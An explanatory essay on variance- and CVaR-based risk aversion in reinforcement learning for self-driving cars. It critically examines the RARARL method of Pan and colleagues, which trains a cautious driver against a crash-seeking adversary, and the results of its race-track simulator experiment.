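# Minimising variance to train low-risk policies in reinforcement learning, with autonomous driving as the main example

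## Why a high average reward can hide fatal accidents

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward after each one. The usual goal is the highest average reward. That average can be high even when a small share of runs ends in disaster, which in driving may mean someone's death. One remedy is to make the program prefer actions whose estimated future reward has low variance (little spread). Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARARL), combined that preference with a second learner trained to make the car crash.

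### States, actions and returns

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry on a two-lane road. The state is the information available to the car's controller at one moment, such as the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles. The actions are the controller's options, here overtaking or following. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the agent is the program that learns and applies the policy. After each action, the state changes and the agent receives a reward, perhaps a small positive number for progress and a large negative one for a crash.

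The return, written G, is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the agent looks. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, an agent with a γ of 0.95 looks about two seconds ahead, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Two overtakes that begin in the same state can end differently, so the return is random. The Q-value is the average, or expected, return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards.

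Q-learning estimates Q-values from experience. The agent starts with arbitrary guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s and a are the state and the action, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next state. The bracket is the difference between the old guess and the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate η sets how far the guess moves. If the agent keeps its guesses in a simple table, they converge to the correct values for the best policy, provided that it tries every action in every state infinitely often and η shrinks at a suitable rate. The first condition is hard to meet when some actions lead to crashes. The update also does not track how widely the returns vary around their average.

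### Overtaking or following

Suppose that overtaking a lorry gives a return of +10 in 99 cases out of 100, and in the other case causes a head-on crash with a return of −500. Following the lorry always gives a return of 4. The Q-value of overtaking is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−500) = 4.9, which is more than 4, so an agent that maximises the average return overtakes every time and crashes, on average, once in every hundred attempts.

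The two actions differ in return variance, the average squared distance of the return from its mean. For overtaking it is 0.99 × (10 − 4.9)² + 0.01 × (−500 − 4.9)², or about 2,575. For following it is zero. If the designer subtracts 0.001 times the variance from each average, the score for overtaking drops to about 2.3, the score for following stays at 4, and the agent follows. Any multiplier above roughly 0.00035 has this effect. The mathematics does not determine the multiplier, so the designer has to choose it.

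Conditional value at risk (CVaR), another common measure of risk, is the average return over the worst share α of outcomes. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021), a study of simulated cars at intersections, writes it as the mean of the return's quantiles below α. For overtaking, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes are the 1 per cent that are crashes and 4 per cent that are ordinary successes, so the CVaR at α = 0.05 is (0.01 × (−500) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −92. For following, it is 4.

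Both measures reverse the choice here, but they disagree when the rare outcome is good. If a reward of +520 replaces the crash at the same probability, the variance is still 2,575, because 520 is as far above 10 as −500 is below it. With a multiplier of 0.005, an agent that penalises variance scores overtaking at 15.1 − 12.9 = 2.2 and stays behind the lorry, which scores 4, even though overtaking never brings less than 10. The CVaR over the worst 5 per cent is 10, so an agent using it would overtake.

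### Two meanings of variance

The phrase "variance of expected future reward" can mean two things. One is the return variance computed above, which measures how much the return varies from one overtake to the next. The other is the variance among estimates of the expected return. The expected return of overtaking is a single number, 4.9, so it has no variance itself, but estimates of it can differ. A designer can train an ensemble of value estimators on different samples of the same experience and measure the spread of the Q-values they give to one action. This spread, the ensemble variance, measures how much the estimators disagree, and Pan and colleagues use it as the risk of an action. Hoel and colleagues compute both variances and treat them separately.

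The law of total variance connects them:

Var(G) = E[Var(G | model)] + Var(E[G | model])

"Model" stands for one hypothesis about how the world works, such as one value of the crash probability, and the outer average and variance run over all the hypotheses the agent still considers possible. The first term is the spread of returns with the hypothesis fixed. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) identifies this term with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world and which more data does not remove. The second term is the spread of expected returns across hypotheses, which an ensemble approximates with its members' Q-values. The paper identifies it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of experience and which more data reduces. Hoel and colleagues give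 an example of each: a car approaching an intersection with a blocked view faces aleatoric uncertainty about whether another vehicle will emerge, and a car trained only in normal traffic faces epistemic uncertainty when it meets a speeding driver.

If every member of the ensemble learns the overtaking problem perfectly, they all give overtaking a value of 4.9, so any penalty on their disagreement is zero. The agent overtakes, and the chance of a head-on crash is still 1 per cent. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that, in general, the variance is all epistemic with no data and all aleatoric with unlimited data.

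Even when hypotheses disagree substantially, their disagreement can contribute far less variance than chance does. Suppose the agent considers two crash probabilities equally likely, zero and 2 per cent. The expected returns are 10 and −0.2, which average 4.9 as before, and the variance between them is about 26. The variance within each hypothesis, which comes from chance, averages about 2,549. The total is still 2,575, and disagreement accounts for 1 per cent of it. Applying a multiplier of 0.001 to the ensemble variance would subtract only 0.026, which would not change the choice. Reversing the choice would take a multiplier of about 0.035, a hundred times the multiplier that was enough for return variance.

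Ensemble variance can still be a useful stand-in for the variance of returns while the agent has little experience. If each member averages the returns of its own n overtakes, the members' estimates have a variance of about 2,575/n, so actions with more variable returns also produce more disagreement. That variance falls from about 26 after 100 overtakes each to 0.26 after 10,000, although overtaking remains just as dangerous.

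Whether a designer should penalise epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty depends on the problem. Depeweg and colleagues trained a learner on a fixed batch of recorded data and weighted the two penalties separately in its objective. On a simulator with the traits of industrial plant, penalising only epistemic uncertainty gave the best trade-off between running cost and the learner's errors about the system, and adding an aleatoric penalty made the results worse. On a wind-turbine simulator, policies with a heavy aleatoric penalty gave the best trade-offs, which the researchers attribute to the effect of turbulence on cost.

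### Rare, irreversible and priced by hand

An agent that overtakes 100 times, with a 1 per cent risk of crashing each time, has a 37 per cent chance of never crashing (0.99 to the power of 100). If it doesn't crash, its records show only returns of +10. Every ensemble member that learns from samples of those records also estimates 10, so the members' estimates are identical but wrong. The return variance and CVaR calculated from the same records also show no risk. Fatal crashes on real roads are far rarer than this. At a crash probability of one in a million, still with a return of −500, even the true CVaR over the worst 5 per cent is 9.99 and the true variance is about 0.26, so neither correction would keep the car behind the lorry.

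Another difficulty is that death is irreversible, whereas averages suit losses that later gains can make up for. In the formal model, a crash usually leads to an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where it earns no more reward. The crash therefore lowers the agent's total reward only by the rewards it forgoes and any penalty the designer has set. If every step carries a small penalty for delay, ending the run early can even increase the total. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example in which each move carries a penalty of 1, the goal is two moves away and an unsafe state is one move away. If entering the unsafe state also carries a penalty of 1, the best policy goes straight there. It heads for the goal only if that penalty exceeds 2.

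A crash can become unavoidable well before the impact, as when a car is already going too fast to stop in time. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure for all time the viability kernel. Once the agent leaves this set, no later action can prevent failure.

Designers set the penalty for a crash by hand, and some scale it with speed or damage, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), for example, the collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. The penalty is therefore 500 at a standstill and 36,500 at the car's top speed of 6 metres per second, compared with 4 for a lane change. Pan and colleagues use a penalty of 2.5 whether the car is damaged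 or only stuck, with much smaller rewards for progress. Other reward terms also vary between papers. In the table of reward terms in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, 21 papers penalise steering effort and four penalise jerky motion.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) examines ten published reward functions for driving, nine of which allow a comparison between a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine give the crash the higher return. The paper also calculates how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher. Even the strictest reward function allows 2,000 times the crash rate roughly estimated for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. (One of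 the nine belongs to a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.) All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily, so the resulting numbers are weak evidence of how large the penalty for a crash should be.

### The case for a larger crash penalty

Arguably, a larger crash penalty would fix this problem while the agent still maximises average reward. In the overtaking example, overtaking and staying behind the lorry have the same average reward when the penalty is 590, since 9.9 − 0.01 × 590 = 4. With any larger penalty, an agent that maximises average reward stays behind the lorry, even without a variance term.

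Under certain conditions, a large enough penalty for failure provably makes optimal policies safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives the basic argument: the penalty must be large enough that the most an agent can collect on a path ending in failure is less than the least it can collect by staying safe forever. Massiani and colleagues study systems without randomness, in which failure follows within a bounded time once it is unavoidable. They prove that some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe wherever safety is still possible. These policies are also the best of the safe ones, and this remains true for larger penalties. Nangue Tasse and colleagues include randomness. Their sufficient penalty grows with the length of a run and the randomness of the environment, and it grows without bound as the agent's influence over whether it ends up safe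 approaches zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the result to agents that are also rewarded for varied behaviour, showing that a finite penalty suffices for any tolerated level of risk above zero.

On this view, a variance penalty is redundant at best. If the penalty for a crash and the estimated probability of one are both right, the average reward already accounts fully for crashes, and subtracting a multiple of the variance penalises the same crash twice. The argument is strong, but it depends on both conditions.

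The right penalty for a crash is hard to find because it depends on the rest of the problem. With a crash probability of one in a million, the break-even penalty in the overtaking example rises from 590 to about 6 million. Discounting also shrinks the penalty's effect. If the crash comes five seconds after the fatal decision, in steps of a tenth of a second with γ at 0.95, a penalty of 500 counts as only about 38 when the agent makes that decision. Massiani and colleagues show that the required penalty grows exponentially with the ratio of the time to failure to the agent's horizon. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the reward in money, which would at least give the penalty a basis outside the training process. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020.

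Very large penalties can also make training harder. An agent that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving gets better. In grid-world tests by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, larger penalties meant longer training. In the planner with the 36,500-point collision penalty, values changed so abruptly near a crash that the collision part had to be learned separately.

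A penalty also works poorly where some risk is acceptable, as on any public road. The agent in the example always overtakes when the penalty is below 590 and never does when it is above. At exactly 590, both choices have the same expected reward. No penalty can make the agent overtake one time in ten, even if the designer had decided to allow that much risk. Massiani and colleagues prove the general point with a similar two-action problem and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that permit a non-zero risk.

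Estimating the crash probability accurately is harder than setting a large enough crash penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1,000, well above the level at which overtaking and following are equally good. At the true crash probability of 1 per cent, overtaking is worth −0.1 and the agent should follow. If the agent estimates half a per cent from its experience, it values overtaking at 4.95 and pulls out. If it has never seen a crash, it multiplies the penalty by zero, so increasing the penalty has no effect. For this reason, Pan and colleagues object to methods that estimate risk from sampled drives, which may never include a bad outcome. They use an adversary to produce the crashes that ordinary training leaves out.

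## How a cautious driver and its adversary are trained

RARARL adds a measure of risk to an older method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to move while a second learner, the adversary, disturbed them. They wanted to stop policies that work in simulation from failing elsewhere, which often happens because the simulated friction or masses are slightly wrong. Such errors affect a robot much as extra forces would. For example, a floor with more friction than expected is like a push against the direction of motion wherever a foot touches it. No designer can list every possible error in advance, so Pinto and colleagues had the adversary learn which forces do the most harm.

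### Training against an opponent

In RARL, both agents observe the state and act at the same time. The protagonist moves the robot's joints, and the adversary pushes on points the designers chose, such as both feet of a two-legged walker or the centre of a pole balanced on a cart. The protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the game is zero-sum. The protagonist first learns for several rounds while the adversary's policy stays fixed. Then the adversary learns against a fixed protagonist, and the cycle repeats. The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist could otherwise adapt too narrowly to one set of disturbances.

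The designers also limit how hard the adversary can push. RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning when the limit is zero, but learning becomes unstable when it is very high, and in the extreme case the protagonist can never do its task. Pinto and colleagues connect this limit to CVaR, arguing that a stronger adversary exposes the protagonist to a worse share of outcomes. The connection is loose because their formula averages over the worst share of possible worlds, each scored by its expected return, and the algorithm never calculates that share. Instead, each agent maximises its own expected reward against the other.

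Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on six simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". For each task, they trained 50 policies from different random starting points and compared RARL with the same learning algorithm without an adversary. On the four tasks with plotted learning curves, RARL policies received more reward on average, even without disturbances. The gap between the best single policies was smaller. RARL's best policy scored higher on the walker (5,854 against 5,418) and the half-cheetah, another two-legged body (5,444 against 5,093), but slightly lower on the hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and a swimming robot (354 against 358). RARL's higher average on the hopper and the swimmer must therefore have come from the weaker training runs.

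RARL policies also did better against a new adversary trained specifically to disturb them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* also varied the robot's mass and the ground's friction after training, and RARL again scored higher for most combinations. The adversary's tactics were easy to interpret. When the cart stood still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of motion, so the cart had to speed up to keep the pole upright and risked running out of track. However, these tests score total reward, so they give little information about how often a rare disaster occurs.

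### Why lowering the average may not cause crashes

Pan and colleagues argue that an adversary of this kind would seldom cause a catastrophe such as a car crash, because it only tries to lower total reward and does not look for extreme outcomes. For example, suppose the adversary can brake, which always lowers the protagonist's return by 6, or swerve, which causes a crash one time in a hundred, lowering the return by 500, and otherwise has no effect. Swerving lowers the return by 5 on average, so an adversary that minimises the average return brakes, and the protagonist never experiences the crash.

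The argument depends on the numbers. If the crash penalty were 700, swerving would lead to a penalty of 7 on average, and the same adversary would swerve. So a larger crash penalty would make even a RARL adversary more dangerous, provided it had caused enough crashes to learn the size of the penalty.

RARL's adversary applied forces, and the experimenters changed mass and friction after training. Pan and colleagues therefore inaccurately describe RARL's disturbances as limited to a few parameters such as mass and friction.

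### Variance as risk, and an ensemble to estimate it

The adversary seeks extreme outcomes and the protagonist avoids them, so both need a numerical estimate of each action's risk. Pan and colleagues took the idea of treating variance as risk from one paper and the method of estimating variance from another, but the two papers measure different things.

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2016), in *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go*, estimate return variance for a fixed policy. Their method learns the mean return J and the mean squared return M from each state, and then takes V = M − J². In the overtaking example, M is 0.99 × 10² + 0.01 × 500² = 2,599 and J² is about 24, which gives the familiar variance of 2,575. Working with M is convenient because it follows a linear equation that links each state to the next:

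M(x) = r² + 2γr E[J(x′)] + γ² E[M(x′)]

Here x is the current state, r its reward and x′ the random next state. An agent can therefore learn M step by step, much as it learns Q-values. Tamar and colleagues' V measures only the spread due to chance, which they distinguish from a variance that also includes uncertainty about the model.

Pan and colleagues rejected this method because it assumes a limited number of states, which is only partly right. The formal model has finitely many states, but Tamar and colleagues mainly aimed to handle problems too large for exact calculation, so they approximated J and M with weighted sums of features. They used no neural networks and only evaluated policies, so their method would have needed further work to train a driver that learns from camera images.

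*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the estimation method. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q-values and learns from random batches of stored experience. The bootstrapped version has several output "heads", each of which makes its own estimates and can learn from its own sample of the experience. At the start of each episode (one run of the task), the agent picks a head at random and follows it until the episode ends. If one head happens to give an untried action a high Q-value, the agent will try that action when it follows that head.

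Following one head for a whole episode lets the agent carry out a plan over many steps. In tests where the best reward lay at the end of a long chain of states, agents that switched heads at every step failed to find it as the chain grew. Across 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30 per cent faster than DQN on average. Osband and colleagues used disagreement between heads to guide exploration, but they also suggested that it could be crucial where a poorly understood action is dangerous. RARARL uses disagreement in both ways, with the adversary seeking actions on which its heads disagree and the protagonist avoiding them.

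### Ten estimates of every action

Each RARARL agent has ten heads, a number Pan and colleagues chose as a compromise between a usable estimate of variance and a reasonable training time. Layers shared by all the heads reduce a sequence of four camera images to 512 numbers, from which each head computes one Q-value for each of the car's nine actions. Sharing layers saves computation, but Osband and colleagues note that it also makes the heads less diverse. RARARL shares one more layer than their network did.

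All ten heads share a store of 100,000 of the agent's steps, and a random mask sets which heads learn from each one. Each entry in the mask is a whole number drawn from a Poisson distribution, and a head skips an experience when its entry is zero. According to Osband and colleagues, a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 comes closest to the standard statistical bootstrap, which draws new samples from a data set with replacement. With that mean, a head uses about 63 per cent of the experiences in a batch.

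Pan and colleagues report a mean of 0.03, which makes a head skip a given experience 97 per cent of the time. They train on a batch of 32 after every fourth step, so each experience is sampled about eight times before newer ones replace it. At that rate, a given head has only about a one-in-five chance of learning from it. But they also report choosing five of the ten heads for each update, which would mean that almost every head eventually learns from almost every experience. The difference matters for rare events, because a single recorded crash is more likely to make the heads' outputs differ if some heads never learn from it.

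In their Atari experiments, Osband and colleagues trained every head on all the same data, but the heads still developed distinct policies. They suggest that small differences in the random starting weights grew as each head learned from its own later estimates.

For RARARL's heads, the ensemble variance of an action is:

Var(s, a) = (1/k) Σ [Qᵢ(s, a) − Q̃(s, a)]²

Here k is the number of heads, Qᵢ is the estimate of head i, and Q̃ is the mean over all heads. The protagonist (P) subtracts a multiple of this variance from its Q-value, and the adversary (A) adds a multiple of its own:

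Q̂_P(s, a) = Q_P(s, a) − λ_P Var_P(s, a)

Q̂_A(s, a) = Q_A(s, a) + λ_A Var_A(s, a)

Both multipliers are 0.1 in the main experiment. In a 2018 extended abstract, Pan and colleagues used 0.1 for the protagonist and 1 for the adversary.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only four heads. They value overtaking at 10, 12, 2 and 12, perhaps because only the third has learned from a crash, and following at 8, 8, 7 and 9:

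| | Mean | Variance | Protagonist's score | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 9 | 17 | 9 − 1.7 = 7.3 | −9 + 1.7 = −7.3 |
| Follow | 8 | 0.5 | 8 − 0.05 = 7.95 | −8 + 0.05 = −7.95 |

The protagonist follows the lorry, although overtaking has the higher mean. Any multiplier above about 0.06 would make it do so. The adversary's scores assume that its estimates are exactly the negatives of the protagonist's. The risk term makes the adversary overtake, whereas without it the adversary would follow the lorry, since that gives the protagonist less on average.

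The strength of the risk term depends on the scale of the rewards, because variance grows with their square. Suppose a share p of the heads expects a crash, which lowers the reward by 2.5 in RARARL, and the heads otherwise agree. The mean then falls by 2.5p, and the risk term subtracts a further 0.1 × 2.5² × p(1 − p), which is always less than a quarter of the fall in the mean. Unless a crash also makes the car lose a lot of future reward, the risk term adds little to the fall in the mean.

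### Two drivers for one car

Pinto and colleagues considered giving the adversary the same controls as the protagonist, which they compared to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They called this the naive approach and preferred adversaries that could do things the protagonist could not. RARARL gives both agents the same controls but has them take turns instead of acting at the same time. The protagonist drives for ten steps, then the adversary drives for one, and the cycle repeats.

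Pan and colleagues have the protagonist and the adversary take separate turns because a single risky action may not endanger a car, so an adversary may need several steps in a row to create a dangerous situation. Their framework allows this, but in the experiment the adversary gets only one step at a time. It tries to force a crash by pushing the car off course, and the protagonist then has ten steps to correct each push before the adversary acts again.

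Each agent treats the other's steps as part of the environment. When the protagonist takes its last step before handing over, its Q-value for that step moves towards this target:

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² max Q_P(s_{t+2}, a)

The first reward follows the protagonist's own action, and the second follows the adversary's. The last term is the discounted value of the protagonist's best action once it regains control. The protagonist keeps control after each of its other nine steps, so those steps use the ordinary Q-learning target.

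Suppose the protagonist earns 0.1 for driving close to a wall, and the adversary then steers into the wall, earning −2.5. With γ at 0.95, the first two terms of the target add up to about −2.3. The protagonist's estimate for driving close to the wall falls, even though its own action did no damage.

The adversary's target has the same form, but it includes the ten protagonist steps that follow the adversary's action and reverses the sign of every reward. A crash several steps after the action therefore directly raises the action's target. Pan and colleagues store each agent's experience separately, so an agent's target uses nothing from the other agent's steps except their rewards.

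The protagonist drives alone for the first 550,000 steps. Pan and colleagues found that if the adversary joined too early, for example at the start, the protagonist could not earn any reward. The share of random actions falls from 100 per cent to 2 per cent by step 500,000, and the last 50,000 steps of this phase allow learning to settle.

RARL has had similar problems. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), its adversary can learn faster than the protagonist, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and the training unstable. Delaying the adversary's start protects the protagonist early in training, but the adversary can still outpace it later. After step 550,000, RARARL limits the adversary only by giving it a small share of the turns.

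Later methods control the adversary in other ways. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) restrains the adversary so that the protagonist's task gradually gets harder. *Taming the Adversary* leaves the reward unchanged and regulates the adversary through the training objective. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids training a second reinforcement learner, which leaves fewer reward functions to tune. It specifies the adversary's task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

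### Whether the game is zero-sum

Pan and colleagues claim that equal multipliers make the interaction a zero-sum game. The rewards r and −r do add up to zero, but the agents choose actions by their risk-adjusted values. With equal multipliers λ, those add up to:

Q̂_P + Q̂_A = (Q_P + Q_A) + λ(Var_A − Var_P)

The total is zero if the adversary's estimates are the exact negatives of the protagonist's, as in the four-head example. Training doesn't ensure this, because the two agents learn from different experiences and the same action has different consequences for each. After overtaking, the protagonist usually controls the next step too, while the adversary immediately returns control to the protagonist.

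The protagonist also gets far more experience, taking 1.05 million of the first 1.1 million steps while the adversary takes 50,000. The variance across heads is therefore unlikely to be the same for both, so results proved for zero-sum games do not automatically apply to RARARL.

### What the risk term can change

The risk term measures disagreement between the heads, not the spread of outcomes. In Atari games, Osband and colleagues saw all the heads agree at clearly crucial moments and disagree at less important ones. If the same happens in driving, the penalty could be smallest where a mistake would do the most harm.

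The learning targets also omit the risk term. They use the highest Q-value in the next state, even if a cautious agent would choose a different action there. Suppose each head is trained on its own later estimates, as in bootstrapped DQN, with no discounting or intermediate rewards. One step before the car reaches the lorry, the four heads' estimates for the approach are 10, 12, 7 and 12, because each uses the value of that head's highest-valued next action. For the third head, that action is following the lorry, with a value of 7. The mean is 10.25 and the variance is about 4.2, compared with a variance of 17 for overtaking itself. For a protagonist that will follow the lorry, the mean should be 8. The targets therefore overestimate the value of the approach for a cautious driver, and they do not carry the full variance of overtaking back to earlier decisions.

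It is also unclear how the protagonist chooses actions during training, because Pan and colleagues describe two procedures. In their text, one randomly selected head chooses every action in an episode, as in bootstrapped DQN. In their algorithm listing, the protagonist usually takes the action with the highest risk-adjusted value and occasionally acts at random. Their descriptions of the compared models support the listing. So does their 2018 abstract, where they state that the Q-value and its variance both determine the action.

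The listing also picks a new random head after each episode, so an agent could combine the two procedures by subtracting the ensemble variance from the chosen head's estimate. In the four-head example, this penalty would not change any head's preference. The first, second and fourth heads would still prefer overtaking, and the third would still prefer following. The first head would score overtaking at 8.3 and following at 7.95 after the penalty. The penalty changes the decision in this example only if the agent subtracts it from the mean.

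Pan and colleagues say that the agent uses only the mean Q-value at test time. The protagonist in the example would then overtake, because overtaking has a mean of 9 and following has a mean of 8, even if it had always followed during training. If so, any caution in the trained driver has to come from its training experience.

The adversary can provide such experience by causing crashes, which lower the protagonist's Q-values for actions that leave the car exposed, such as driving close to a wall. Because the mean Q-values of these actions fall, the protagonist would become more cautious even without a risk term.

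The protagonist's own risk term has a less direct effect, by changing which actions the protagonist tries. Against a fixed adversary and with unlimited experience of every action, a table of Q-values would end up the same with or without the term. With limited experience and a neural network, the term can change the result, but not always for the better. If the protagonist avoids an action because its heads disagree about the action's value, it gathers little of the experience that would reduce the disagreement. The adversary may take that action, but the step goes into the adversary's store. The protagonist then learns about the situations before and after the action, but gets no direct correction to its estimate for the action.

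A designer could instead keep the risk term after training, and the protagonist in the example would then follow the lorry. This would fit what Osband and colleagues suggested, that disagreement could warn an agent about dangerous actions. If RARARL's drivers use only the mean in tests, comparing drivers trained with and without the risk term can only show how the term affected their learning.

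## What the race-track experiment found

Pan and colleagues tested RARARL in The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS), on the Michigan Speedway track. The driver sees only camera images and at each step chooses one of nine combinations of steering and acceleration. There are no other cars on the track, so driving safely mostly means staying away from the walls.

### Small rewards for progress, a large penalty for crashing

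While the car is moving and undamaged, each step earns:

r = 0.025 v (cos α − |sin α| − 2p/w)

Here v is the car's speed, α is the angle between its heading and the road, p is its distance from the centre line, and w is the width of the road. A car driving straight along the centre line earns 0.025v. Halfway to the edge it earns half as much, and at the edge it earns nothing. A car on the centre line also earns nothing if it points 45 degrees away from the direction of the road.

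If the car is stuck or damaged, the reward is −2.5 instead. Pan and colleagues chose the factor 0.025 to keep the ordinary rewards much smaller than this penalty. They call this design asymmetric, and it is meant to make the driver averse to catastrophes even before any risk term is added.

### Six drivers and three tests

The experiment compares six ways of training a driver. The first is a plain DQN with a single set of Q-values, and the second is an ensemble of ten heads. Both train without interference. Two more ensembles train with random interference, in which the car takes one random action after every ten steps by the protagonist. Only one of these two protagonists has the risk term.

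In the last two conditions, a learned adversary replaces the random actions. Both agents have a risk term in RARARL, and neither does in the version that stands in for RARL. That version still uses the ensemble, the turn-taking and the shared controls, so it is not the algorithm that Pinto and colleagues tested.

Each driver then takes three tests: one without interference, one with a random action after every ten of its own, and one where an adversary chooses that extra action. The table gives the average catastrophe reward per episode, which counts only the −2.5 penalties for crashing or getting stuck, so a driver that did neither would score zero.

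| Training | No interference | Random actions | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, random actions, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary, risk terms (RARARL) | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

### The adversary and the risk term together

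The last four rows cover random and adversarial interference in training, each with and without a risk term. In the adversarial test, adding the risk term to random training improves the score by only 0.1, from −2.1 to −2.0. Switching from random actions to an adversary, without a risk term, improves it by 1.1. Combining the two changes helps far more in this test than their separate gains would suggest. RARARL, which uses both, scores −0.1, whereas adding the two gains to −2.1 would give −0.9.

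The random test gives much weaker support for that conclusion. The risk term alone improves the score by 0.6 and the adversary alone by 0.5. Added together, these gains would take the score from −1.0 to above zero, which is impossible, so the limit at zero could hide any extra benefit from combining them. The risk term removes 60 per cent of the penalty after random training and 80 per cent after adversarial training, a modest difference for figures with one decimal place.

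In the random test, replacing a single DQN with an ensemble (the first two rows) improves the score by 1.9, nearly twice as much as all the later additions combined. Anyone comparing RARARL only with a plain DQN would therefore attribute the ensemble's improvement to the adversary and the risk term. In the test without interference, most of the improvement comes from adding random actions in training, which raises the ensemble's score from −0.90 to −0.10. Perhaps the random actions gave the driver practice in recovering from positions it would otherwise rarely reach.

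### From penalties to crashes

Each penalty is 2.5, so RARARL's score of −0.1 in the adversarial test means an average of 0.04 penalties per episode. If an episode contains at most one penalty, the driver crashes or gets stuck in 4 per cent of episodes (2 to 6 per cent, allowing for rounding). On the same assumption, the driver trained with an adversary but no risk terms fails in 40 per cent of episodes, and the two randomly trained drivers fail in 80 and 84 per cent.

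The assumption cannot hold for every driver. The plain DQN's score of −4.0 is equivalent to an average of 1.6 penalties per episode, so some of its episodes must contain more than one. If the same is true of RARARL, fewer than 4 per cent of its episodes contained a failure.

Without interference, RARARL's driver still receives about one penalty in every 31 episodes, which is often enough for a learner to meet many of them in training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about crashes so rare that ordinary training would miss them, which are the problem the adversary is supposed to solve on real roads.

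### Two changes at once

RARARL gives a risk term to both the protagonist and the adversary, so the improvement from −1.0 to −0.1 may not be due to the protagonist's caution. Training against a more dangerous adversary could produce a better driver even if the protagonist's own risk term had no effect.

The experiment does not include the two training conditions needed to separate the two effects: a cautious protagonist against an adversary with no risk term, and a protagonist with no risk term against a risk-seeking adversary. Pan and colleagues attribute the gain to both changes, since the risk term pushes the adversary towards dangerous regions and the protagonist away from them.

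The random-interference rows isolate the effect of the protagonist's risk term, because random actions have no risk preference. The term helps when the test interference is random (−1.0 to −0.4), but barely helps against an adversary (−2.1 to −2.0). These rows are the best evidence in the table that caution helps on its own, but they also suggest that caution does not prepare a driver for deliberate interference absent from its training.

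The size of the gain in the adversarial rows is harder to explain by caution, because the protagonist's risk term can be small compared with a crash's effect on the mean Q-value. Pan and colleagues also call the term a "variance guided exploration term", which is consistent with the possibility that it helps only by changing what happens during training.

The 2018 abstract used a multiplier for the adversary ten times the one in the 2019 paper, so its results might have shown how much the adversary's risk-seeking matters. However, Pan and colleagues published those results, for the same six conditions, only as curves, with no table to compare with the 2019 one. They concluded that agents trained with an adversary had significantly fewer catastrophes than agents trained without one, and the 2019 paper draws the same comparison. That comparison mixes the effect of the adversary with the effect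 of the risk terms. The relevant comparison for the value of penalising variance is between the last two rows of the 2019 table.

### The opponent used for testing

The adversarial test may favour RARARL. Pan and colleagues called the opponent "our trained adversarial agent" in 2018 and described it only as a trained adversarial agent in 2019. If this is the adversary from RARARL's own training, RARARL's driver had already trained against it for hundreds of thousands of steps, while the other drivers had not faced it before.

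A trading experiment suggests how much such familiarity could matter. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* (Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal, 2021) extended RARARL's approach to a simulated stock market. It trained one risk-averse trader with an adversary and another without, and compared their Sharpe ratios, which measure profit relative to its variability. Against the adversary it had trained with, the first trader scored 0.93 to the second's 0.53, a lead of 77 per cent. When traders acting at random disturbed the market instead, the scores were 1.07 and 0.95, a lead of only 12 per cent. The lead may have been larger against the adversary simply because it was a harder opponent, but the first trader had also trained against it.

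A fairer test would freeze each trained driver and then train a new adversary against it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method called RACER and several earlier methods, on simulated walking and balancing tasks. Each protagonist trained with an adversary then faces a new adversary that has learned its particular weaknesses.

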